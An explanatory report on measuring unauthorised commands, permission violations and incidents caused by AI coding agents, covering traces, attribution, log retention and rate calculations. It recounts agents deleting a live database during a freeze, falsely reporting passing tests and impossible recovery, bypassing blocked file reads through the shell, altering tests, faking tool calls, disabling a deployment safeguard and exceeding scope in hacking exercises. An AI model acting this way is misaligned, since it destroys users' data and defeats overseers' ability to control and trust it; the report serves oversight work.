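# Metrics and incident reporting for AI coding agents acting on software systems

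## What coding agents do and which failures need measuring

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands and editing files, reading each result before it chooses the next step. Unlike earlier coding assistants, which suggested code for a programmer to paste in, an agent opens the files, runs the tests and makes the changes itself. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) name Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Cursor among the leading products and report that they have millions of users. Because agents act directly on software systems, they can delete data, leak passwords and break services as well as write faulty code. To measure such failures, an organisation has to record what the agent did, identify which actions nobody had approved, and count the harm and the repairs that followed.

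### The agent loop

The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, passes it instructions, runs the actions specified in that text and enforces permissions. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the cycle for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model may respond with a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness then runs the command, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A session is one continuous run of this kind on a user's task.

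The way the loop stops matters for measurement because nothing in the loop Bolin describes compares the agent's closing message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", with the file. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verification as a phase after gathering context and taking action, but the agent still checks its own work.

Agents can also lose the user's instructions during long sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces an overlong conversation with a shorter version, which may leave the instructions out. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that in 28 of them, the agent had lost the user's instructions this way and carried on without them.

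An agent's reach depends on its tools and its credentials (the passwords, keys and account rights it uses). Some tools are built into the harness, which can check each call to them. The shell tool is much broader, since it runs any command the computer accepts. Users can also connect their own tools, and Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox (a restricted area that limits which files and networks a command can touch) does not cover those. An agent on a user's machine normally runs with that user's privileges, so it can delete any folder the user's account can, even if the user would not have agreed to it.

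### Two routes to a running system

Software teams have a standard process for changing a system that people depend on. A programmer saves a set of edits as a commit, usually on a branch, which is a separate line of work. The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the commit to the main code. Colleagues review the proposal, someone merges it, and deployment puts the new version into production, the live system with real users and data.

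An agent can take the same path. GitHub restricts the cloud version of its Copilot agent to pushing to a single branch, and a human has to review and merge the result. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review Copilot output* excludes the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task, so another reviewer must agree. Every stage leaves a record and gives someone a chance to stop the change. If the fault still gets through, the team can revert the change, which means making a new code change that undoes it, or roll back the running system or its data to an earlier state. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that degrade a service and need a fix or rollback.

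When an agent deletes a file through the shell, alters a table in a live database or asks a cloud service to remove a server, the change takes effect immediately, with no pull request for anyone to review. Any safeguard therefore has to stop the command before it runs. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unquoted tilde as the path to that directory.

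Whether such a command can be undone depends on what copies exist. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish the outcome, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took the user substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. These figures may overstate the share of severe cases, because people post about disasters more readily than about small slips and the researchers are arguing for a filesystem they designed. They also don't show how often harm occurs, because the collection doesn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong. Even so, they show that a plan to restore data afterwards will not cover every direct command.

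Building a program is an ordinary step in preparing a pull request, but Zhong and colleagues point out that a malicious component can use the build to read the user's private keys. The approval prompt would show only a harmless-looking build command.

### The four outcomes

An unauthorised command goes beyond what the user or the system's owner approved, whether or not the access controls allowed it. The wider term, unauthorised action, also includes file edits and requests to cloud services. In one case from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked an agent to find a file in a project, and the agent searched the entire home directory. The task did not call for such a wide search, although the user's account permitted it.

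A permission violation is an unauthorised action that breaks an explicit instruction, written rule or access setting. In several reports, a harness blocked an agent from reading a file with the built-in tool, and the agent then read the same file through the shell. Such a violation is easier to establish than an unauthorised action that only departs from what the user meant, because the action can be compared with a specific setting.

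Harm needs to be counted separately. An AI-related incident is an event that disrupts a service or harms data, security or people, and that an agent's action or an AI-written change helped cause. Laws and public databases define these incidents differently. If a check blocked the action, or it was harmless only by luck, the event is a near miss.

Rollbacks of AI-written changes, counted together with reverts, record repair. They pick up faults that a team quietly undid without ever declaring an incident.

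None of these counts can substitute for another. An agent may break a rule without causing harm, and a change that everyone approved may take a service down. The worst losses may not lead to a rollback, because no earlier state is left to restore.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

On Replit's platform, customers describe an application in plain language and an agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the project had a file of standing instructions that barred the agent from making changes without explicit permission. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody changes anything. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live application. Lemkin admits in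 SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* that he had never imagined they shared a database.

On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database during the freeze. Heise reports that his screenshots show the agent stating that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission after the database appeared empty. This command runs a script defined by the project. Scripts with this name conventionally change the database's structure to match the description in the code, which can discard data that no longer fits. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent had also claimed its unit tests passed, and that he discovered the problem only when a batch job failed and he pressed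 for a reason.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. A report by The Register, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), quotes his post of 19 July saying that the rollback did work. The next day he tried again to impose a freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

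Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied in a public post on 20 July, which NDTV reproduces in part. He confirmed the central event but did not address much of the detail.

| Event | What Lemkin reported | What Masad confirmed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes during the freeze | The agent ignored repeated instructions, and did so again on 20 July | He acknowledged the "code freeze" complaint and promised a planning-only mode | Permission violation |
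| Command against the live database | Screenshots in which the agent named the command | The agent "in development deleted data from the production database"; he did not name the command | Unauthorised command, and also a permission violation |
| Loss of records | About 2,400 records of people and companies | The deletion, without figures | AI-related incident |
| Claim that recovery was impossible | The agent made the claim and it proved wrong | Backups existed, with a one-click restore | None of the four, though it could have delayed the repair |
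| Recovery | The rollback worked | The existence of backups; he did not describe this particular restore | Rollback |

Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem, a written account of what happened and why. No postmortem appears to be public, so the order of events is known mainly from Lemkin's posts, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence. The agent's much-quoted explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, is weak evidence about the cause because the model generated it when Lemkin asked for a reason. A log of the agent's commands would be much stronger evidence.

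Even the number of broken instructions is uncertain. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about the freeze. The Register gives the same figure right after describing a separate fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear from that account what he had forbidden eleven times.

The unauthorised command is a clearer case, but a count of blocked requests would not have included it. The agent had working access to the live data, so the access controls refused nothing.

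Accounts differ on how serious the event was. heise reports that Lemkin told his followers the data was real but the application was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack thought "production" was a grand word for a pet project. The AI-generated text in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to "permanent data loss", which is inconsistent with the recovery. By every account, the event meets the plain definition of an incident because real records disappeared for a time, but any judgement of its severity should take the recovery into account.

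Accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin did so manually, while the Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Either way, the repair restored data and may not have changed any code, so a team that searched its code history for reverts could miss it.

Replit has since blocked the agent from modifying the production database, according to its documentation page *Development and production*. The database's structure now changes only when the user publishes the application and approves the changes. The same documentation warns that publishing can still drop a table's data if the table was renamed and the user does not confirm the rename. Replit has also changed what "rollback" means. The instructions that The Stack quoted in July 2025 described a rollback that included database changes, but Replit now leaves the database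 out by default and restores live data in a separate operation. Comparisons of rollback counts on the platform across those dates need to account for this change.

### What task success, lines of code and benchmark scores leave out

Task success can miss these failures because it is often the agent that reports the success. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent had reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account, for instance by fabricating test results, in another 11%. Some agents altered the tests until they passed. Users are a better but imperfect check. Where their awareness was known, they noticed the harm only later in 10% of cases and had not noticed it at all in 8%.

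Even an honest, independent test of success measures only whether the requested work got done, not what else changed. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, using a filesystem that showed the effects of each command and let the agent undo them. The agents detected and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, the destructive change looked to the agent like part of the job, and only the user's final review could keep it from reaching the real files.

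Lines of code measure an agent's output only when it changes code, not when it runs commands directly on a system. The command that Lemkin's agent said it had run may not have added any lines to the project, and deleting 2,400 records adds none. Even for code changes, failure can raise the count, since a faulty change and its replacement both add to the total lines written.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method, usually run the agent in a disposable copy of a project and grade the result with tests. This is sensible for comparing skill, but a disposable copy has no customers to disrupt and no owner whose approval the agent needs, and the grading seldom covers files outside the task. To study side effects, Zhong and colleagues had to devise a test that tracked the user, the agent and the filesystem together. On their 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99%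 of the time both with and without the protective filesystem, so the success score was the same whether the user could still reject the agent's changes or the changes had already taken effect.

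## Recording what an agent did and on whose authority

Neither Lemkin nor Replit appears to have published the trace (the stored record of the agent's session) from the July 2025 deletion. Measuring any of the four outcomes requires such a record. To count unauthorised commands, a team has to know both what the user asked for and what ran. To attribute an outage to an agent, the team needs a log that distinguishes the agent's actions from those of the engineer whose password it was using.

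### One command, field by field

The log entry below is invented. A developer asks an agent to clear out old test tables. The agent finds `orders_tmp`, a table of live orders in the production database, mistakes it for an old test table and deletes it. The project's instruction file forbids changes to production without permission.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Session 4417, event 212, 14:03 | In which run did this happen, and after what? |
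| User request | "Clear out the old test tables" | What did the user want? |
| Standing instructions | Instruction file, version 9: no production changes without permission | Which rules applied at that moment? |
| Model and harness | Model requested, model that responded, harness version | Which software should the team test or withdraw? |
| Identity and credential | Agent working for J. Ortiz, database account `app_admin` | Whose rights did the command use? |
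| Exact command | `psql $PROD_URL -c "DROP TABLE orders_tmp"` | What ran, and against which system? |
| Approval | Automatic, under a rule allowing every `psql` command | Who or what let it run? |
| Result | Success | Did the command take effect? |
| State changed | Table gone, 48,210 rows; last backup at 02:00 | What does the team have to restore? |

These fields are enough to classify the event. The user asked about test tables, so the command was unauthorised, and because it broke a written rule, it was also a permission violation. The business lost order records, which makes it an incident. Restoring the backup would be the rollback, but it would lose twelve hours of newer orders. If the record left out the standing instructions, reviewers could disagree about whether there was a violation. Only the approval field shows whether a person clicked "yes" or a broad rule let the command through.

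Claude Code can export much of this record, although Niemi, writing for the monitoring company Elastic, notes that users have to turn the export on. According to *Claude Code*, a guide from Last9, another monitoring vendor, one event gives the result and source of each permission decision, and another gives the shell command and whether it succeeded. All events that follow from one user request share an identifier. For Cowork, a related product, Anthropic distinguishes between actions that the user approved, actions that the user rejected and actions that started automatically under existing permissions. According to Anthropic's reference pages, newer releases of its desktop app also send the verdict of an automated check on some calls. In a log that covers both older and newer releases, a missing verdict may only mean that the entry came from an older one.

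Version numbers matter when failures rise after an update. According to Anthropic's documentation in July 2025, Claude Code did not include its version by default, whereas Codex attaches its version to every event, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026). *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format that records the model requested separately from the model actually used, since one general name can point to different dated releases. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells the kind of storage their design relies on, and they do not report the system in operation.

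Recording what a command changed is harder than recording the command itself. In Kainan and Hershman's sample log, the harness stores a hash of each file before and after the agent writes to it. A hash is a short value computed from the file's contents, so any edit produces a different one. In the sample, the agent reports in its closing message that a feature is finished, but the hash recorded for the new file is the well-known value for an empty file. That hash is presumably a placeholder, but in a real log the mismatch would expose a false report of success. File hashes would not reveal a deleted database table. To detect that, a team needs the database's own log, matched to the trace by time and credential.

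### No settled standard

Claude Code records a session's identifier as `session.id` and Codex records it as `conversation.id`, so anyone combining their logs has to match the two field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, is working on shared names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation and the model. These fields help reconstruct a session but do not establish who approved a command.

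The names can still change because OpenTelemetry marks them as "Development". In May, Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found no public timeline for a stable version. Wang (2026), writing for the agent software vendor TrueFoundry, reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the names to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August.

As of October 2026, Kainan and Hershman knew of no widely adopted standard for tracing or governing an agent's work. They describe Agent Trace 0.1.0, a proposal for recording who wrote each line of code, and TRACE v0.2, a draft for recording what an execution did. TRACE does not link an execution to the resulting commit, which their own format is meant to do. They also quote the AI verification standard from the security group OWASP. That standard requires logs of security-critical actions to include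 the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision, but it does not require the log to be linked to a commit.

### Whose account the agent uses

When an agent works under a person's account, the systems it touches record its actions as that person's. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,778 commits in its own project, which used agents to help write a machine-checked mathematical proof. Accounts named after agents made 464 of the commits, and human accounts made another 324 that named an agent as co-author, for a combined 28.4%. Early in the project, agents running on developers' computers used the default credentials there, so their commits were not marked as agent work. The other 1,990 commits are therefore a mixture of human and agent work that the code history alone cannot separate. A harness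 trace, if one was kept, could separate them.

Giving the agent its own account solves that problem and lets the owner limit or withdraw the agent's rights without affecting anyone else's. But if twenty developers share the agent, the account name doesn't show which of them asked for the deletion. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which has one user, one history and one set of tools. They propose binding an instance or its actions to a verified person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a legal dispute. They also warn that anyone handling a record can remove identity information stored as metadata.

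The chain gets longer when an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, which may start another. Kainan and Hershman's format has a field for the parent session, but it is optional. If it is empty, an investigator can see that a sub-agent deleted a table on another agent's instructions but cannot trace the command back to a person's request. The fault might lie in that request, in a misleading document that one agent read, or in a garbled message between two agents, and the final command could look the same in each case.

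### What 23 experts would put in a report

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most detailed list of what to record. Its two editorial authors drew on 23 experts from universities and companies, including Microsoft, IBM and the security vendor Snyk, to work out what a report should contain after someone attacks an agent. The causal framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan instead covers incidents without an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues think their description of the agent could also be used when the agent itself caused the harm.

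| Part of the report | Elements |
|---|---|
| The agent and its course of action | Messages between agent and user; reasoning text; origin and version of outside data; everything read and written; autonomy allowed by design; autonomy in effect |
| Its capabilities | Trust boundaries; tools available; tools used, with inputs and responses; actions on the operating system; agent identity; chain of delegation; authentication tokens |
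| Sub-agents and coordination | Planned structure; agents actually involved; coordination protocols; messages between agents |

The list separates the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy the agent exercised before the incident. Autonomy ranges from a person approving the agent's code before it goes live to the user authorising the agent to act continuously with nobody checking. A report needs to record both the allowed and the exercised autonomy, as the invented deletion shows. The design required permission for every production change, but one broad rule meant that nobody saw the command. Describing only the design would have made the agent appear supervised. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same distinction for tools, because an agent may have access to fifty and use two.

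An authentication token can work like a password, so a log should contain an identifier for the token and never the token itself. Otherwise anyone who can read the log may gain the agent's access.

The list is expert judgement, and its authors call the scheme preliminary. They did not test whether an outsider could reconstruct a real incident from a report that followed the scheme, and each expert contributed within a specialism without endorsing every part. Nobody has settled which elements should be mandatory, how to document autonomy, or how long before and after an incident the log has to run. Translating low-level events into actions a reader can understand is also an unsolved problem. A browser agent's log may show a click at a certain position on a page, when the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve".

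### How the marks on AI-written code get lost

A direct command leaves no commit, so the trace and the affected system's logs may be the only record of it. When the agent changes code, the team also needs to be able to tell months later that an agent wrote it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide for researchers who study agents through public code, describes the usual marks of an agent's work. Many agents add a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message, that names the agent as co-author beside the human author. Less often, the agent is listed as the author. Some agents also add a line such as "Generated by: Claude".

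Whether a commit credits an agent depends on settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code's users can replace the attribution with any text and that Cursor's users can turn it off. In three consecutive releases, the code editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author. A jump in commits that credit an agent may therefore come from a new default, even if agents are writing no more code than before.

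Marks can also disappear before a change reaches the main branch. A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit. The trailers are lost if the person merging shortens the combined message, and any that remain also cover human commits in the pull request. Kainan and Hershman note that other routine Git operations rewrite commits before they reach the main branch, and recommend linking sessions only to the version that arrives there.

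Code that someone copies from a chat window into a file has no mark at first to show that AI wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, the contributor said that AI had supplied only autocompletion, and the available evidence was not enough to show who was right. It is also hard to tell who wrote what when AI-written code is mixed with a person's own. One programmer interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) found it "annoying" when new AI-written code was added among their uncommitted edits, because they could not easily separate the two later.

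Line-level attribution connects each line of code to the prompt that produced it. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a tool that keeps this information in Git notes, which are short texts attached to a commit but stored apart from it. If a person later edits an AI-written block, the tool scores how similar the old and new versions are, and it continues to credit the agent if the score is above 0.75. This prevents the agent's code from being labeled as human-written after a formatting change. But if a person introduces a bug by changing one character in a long block, the tool might still attribute the line to the agent.

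Software does not detect agents' commits well enough to replace signatures. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the agents' signatures and tested whether software could still recognise the agents' work. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the main test. The best detector found about half of these, and only a third of the commits it flagged came from agents. It relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, while a typical human one had 10. For commits of similar size from the same project, detection of Claude Code fell close to chance.

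Some of those false alarms may have been commits that an agent did help write, because the study labels a commit "human" whenever it has no recognised agent signature. For the same reason, Horikawa and colleagues treat counts based on signatures as a lower bound. A revert rate based on signed commits covers only the agent work that developers chose to disclose.

### Storage the agent cannot alter

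An agent that runs with its user's privileges can usually edit any log in that user's folders. Kainan and Hershman therefore keep the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools can't access them. When a commit is complete, their system hashes each session log and signs a list of the hashes. If anyone edits a log afterwards, its hash no longer matches the signed one.

The signature shows that an approved program produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the log was complete or true in the first place, and it doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. The program that collects events records only the calls that pass through it, so a session that runs outside it leaves no entry. Kainan and Hershman propose blocking a change whose record is missing. On GitHub this requires care, because a check with the status "skipped" still counts as passed.

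The harness should record the tool calls it executes, because a log built from the model's own text could contain commands that never ran. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found "tool-call spoofing", or faked tool calls, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows what the log captures can design an attack that leaves nothing in it, a problem nobody has solved.

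### How long to keep it

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and the organisations using them to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The EU delayed these requirements in 2026, and they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for others. Kainan and Hershman write that the requirements do not automatically cover a development tool used to build another product, so many coding agents may never fall under them.

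Six months may also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the period can run out before anyone notices an attack planted in small steps. The logs of a faulty change could likewise be gone if it fails only a year after the merge. The articles also don't specify fields for tool calls or delegation, so a company could keep its logs for the full period and still be unable to tell who approved a command.

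### Full traces against privacy and cost

The reason to keep everything is that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a malicious instruction may exist only briefly in the text the model is reading and be gone by the time an investigator looks. Summaries are a poor substitute for full logs. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a team that linked session logs to its development records and found that AI-written summaries of those logs shortened or obscured how the agent had made its decisions. The paper suggests instructing the agent to preserve the important decisions, but the agent would still choose which ones are important.

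A full trace collects whatever passes through the session, which can include customer records, passwords typed into commands and unreleased code. An older edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required tools that capture prompts to let users turn the capture off, for reasons that included privacy and data volume. European data-protection law also expects organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a less obvious danger, that someone might attack a company with a duty to report purely so that the report will disclose its secrets.

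Defaults tend to protect privacy by leaving out the wording of the user's request, which is the field most needed for classification. OpenTelemetry makes the system instructions and the conversation optional. Last9's summary of Claude Code's prompt event lists the length of the user's request but not its wording. From such a log, a team could establish that an agent deleted `orders_tmp` and that a rule allowed it, but not whether the user had asked for it.

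Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence an organisation keeps from the part it discloses, which removes some of the conflict. A team could keep the command, credential, approval and result of every tool call for a long time, since these are short and are used in most counts. It could keep the full text of requests, instructions and reasoning for less time, remove any passwords, and let only a few people read it. If privacy law later requires deletion, the signed statement in Kainan and Hershman's design remains, with the hashes and any facts the team chose to include. But nobody can recover a user's request from a hash, so the team has to classify a suspicious command before the full text is deleted.

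## Counting permission violations and unauthorised commands

Suppose a trace shows that an agent tried to delete a database table nobody had told it to touch. A permission check may have stopped the deletion, or the deletion may have gone through. A single total would hide this difference, so the team needs four separate counts.

### Attempts, blocks, completions and harm

The examples in the table use the invented agent that mistook the live table `orders_tmp` for an old test table.

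| Count | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | Every unauthorised action the agent requested, whatever happened next | The agent requests the deletion |
| Blocked | Attempts that a check, an access control or a person stopped | A rule refuses the command |
| Completed | Attempts that took effect | The table is gone |
| Completed with harm | Completed attempts that disrupted a service or harmed data, security or people | The business loses order records |

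Blocked and completed attempts do not always add up to the total, because some attempts fail without being blocked, for instance when the agent gets a table's name wrong.

The number of attempted violations is the best guide to the agent's own tendencies because it depends least on the safeguards around the agent. The number of completed violations measures the agent and its safeguards together. Harm also depends on luck and backups, and it is usually too rare to show which of two agents is safer.

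Teams can easily confuse the blocked count with a log of refusals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software firm, included a refusal by Claude Code's automatic check. Anthropic, which sells the product, presents this as evidence that the check works. But the check also refuses some harmless actions by mistake, so a refusal does not show that the action was unauthorised. Refusals also vary widely in importance. Inside Anthropic, the same check stopped Claude from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In a blocked count, that case has the same weight as a refused file upload.

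### Five kinds of unauthorised action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes five kinds of unauthorised action, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. The table pairs each kind with a similar case. Two cases come from Anthropic's later post on auto mode. Two more come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, and happened in a simulation of coding work at OpenAI. The fifth happened during a hacking exercise run by the security firm Irregular, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed it in August.

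| Kind | Case from Anthropic's log | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Widening the scope of a request | Asked to "clean up old branches", the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server | Asked to set up read-only billing access at Anthropic, Claude chose a role with full administrative control |
| Using a credential found by chance | After a login error, the agent searched for other access tokens | Asked to investigate duplicate notifications in OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra used a service's secret token to read Slack messages |
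| Guessing the target | Told to "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name | OpenAI reports that a model attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target |
| Sharing data outside | The agent tried to post a script to an outside service to get help with debugging | After an internal upload failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site |
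| Skipping a safety check | A deployment failed a check, and the agent tried again without the check | Asked to deploy unreviewed code in OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra changed the safeguard that prevented it |

The five kinds do not cover everything. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another of OpenAI's simulated cases, GPT-6 Astra set up an hourly helper agent with far broader permissions than its job required. This did no damage itself, but it increased what a second agent could do later. A team that adopts them should therefore keep an "other" category and review it regularly.

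### Why the agent did it

Recording the cause of each violation helps the team choose a remedy. Anthropic distinguishes four causes. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Finally, a model could be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice.

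Whether an action counts should not depend on its cause, because the user did not approve the deletion in any of these cases. The cause is also often hard to establish. For example, Anthropic attributes one deletion of remote branches to overeagerness but also says the agent misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds just as much like an honest mistake.

Asking the agent why it broke a rule rarely establishes the cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied rule-breaking in its own hacking exercises. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models, when asked about their forbidden actions, described them as wrong less than half the time. The models often had not mentioned the rule-breaking in their written reasoning either. "Unknown" is therefore a valid entry in the cause field.

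Anthropic and OpenAI also use the word "misaligned" differently. Anthropic uses it for the fourth cause on its list, a model with its own goal. OpenAI uses it for much milder behaviour, such as overstating success, and says that in coding this behaviour generally comes from overeagerness and from reading instructions too permissively. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and says that only false alarms and artificial tests have ever triggered it. A count of OpenAI's "misalignment flags" therefore mostly measures what Anthropic would call overeager behaviour.

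### Cases that test the definitions

How much the request to "clean up old branches" authorises depends on who reads it. Anthropic's automatic check assumes that anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is sensible for deciding whether to run a command, because a wrong refusal usually causes only a short delay. If the same rule were used for counting, every choice the user hadn't specified would be a violation, including choices the user would have been happy with.

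A narrower reading of the request works better for counting. It covers deleting old branches on the user's own computer but not on the shared server, because colleagues may need the server branches and the user never mentioned them. Deleting the server branches is therefore an unauthorised command, but it is a permission violation only if an instruction, rule or access setting protected them.

Reviewers will still disagree about some requests. In its later study of real sessions, Anthropic had a model score each harmful action from 0 to 10 for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A team without such a scale can mark doubtful cases as unclear and publish the total with and without them.

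A deletion that nobody asked for is unauthorised even if a token technically permits it. The token shows that the system would accept the command, not that anyone wanted it. As in the Replit case, a log of refused commands will not include such a deletion.

Some of the limits on an agent may be unwritten. In an AISI exercise in July 2026, the instructions named the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The agents also had internet access for downloading tools, but nobody told them what else they could use it for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies and tried to make a server with attack code reachable from the public internet. OpenAI explains that AISI counted these actions as unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the exercise and the task did not require them. That is a fair reading of what AISI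 intended, but someone counting only breaches of written rules could reasonably have counted none.

An approval can also be doubtful. In a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission to attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI still counted the attacks as unsanctioned. An owner who sets up such a reply has arguably given the model some discretion, but hardly permission to attack third parties. If a log recorded only "approved", a reader could not tell that the approval was an automated reply telling the model to use its judgement.

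Alarming behaviour can be authorised. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI exercise in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had assigned them that task, so the takeovers do not count as violations.

The team also needs a rule for what counts as one action. An agent can delete forty branches with one command or forty. Anthropic's check treats a chain of joined commands as a single action, and the team can count the same way if it separately records the number of branches deleted.

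### Dividing by calls or by sessions

A raw count means little without the exposure, which is the amount of agent work it came from. Suppose a company compares two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5 | 4 |
| Tool calls | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Sessions | 500 | 1,000 |
| Violations per 100,000 calls | 5 | 10 |
| Violations per 100 sessions | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Agent A commits more violations per session than Agent B, but fewer per call. A averages 200 calls per session and B averages 40, so A has more chances to commit a violation in each session.

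The session rate is more useful for deciding whether staff can leave an agent alone with a task, because staff choose whether to start a session but not how many calls the agent makes. The comparison assumes that the agents' sessions contain similar work. If A's sessions are much larger jobs, the company should compare the agents on a fixed set of tasks.

The call rate is more useful for planning a check that examines every call. At B's rate, such a check would process 10,000 calls for each violation, compared with 20,000 for A. The call rate can also show whether an update has made individual steps riskier when session length has also changed. But most calls only read files or run tests, so an agent can improve its call rate by reading more files. Dividing violations by only the calls that could change something outside the project avoids this.

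Nine violations are too few for the company to be confident in either ranking. If both agents had the same true rate per call, B would produce four or more of the nine about 24% of the time. If they had the same true rate per session, A would produce five or more about 14% of the time.

Those calculations also assume that violations happen independently, which they often do not. Suppose all five of A's violations happened in one session, while B's happened in four sessions. Then 0.2% of A's sessions and 0.4% of B's contained a violation, so B is worse on this measure too. A team should therefore report both the number of violations and the number of sessions that contained at least one.

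A percentage can also mislead when the sessions it is based on are unrepresentative. In its study of real sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions using the automatic check. But the study covered only sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so the figures don't measure how often such harm happens across all sessions. The comparison between the two types of session could also be misleading if the system flags them differently.

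### The UK institute's tests

AISI's study of rule-breaking measured attempts against the number of runs. A run is one agent's complete try at a task, similar to a session. Each task is to find a hidden piece of text by hacking a simulated system within a defined scope. An action counted if it went outside the scope or broke an explicit rule in pursuit of a shortcut. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each of five models did 475 runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 runs), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the lowest, at 7.8%.

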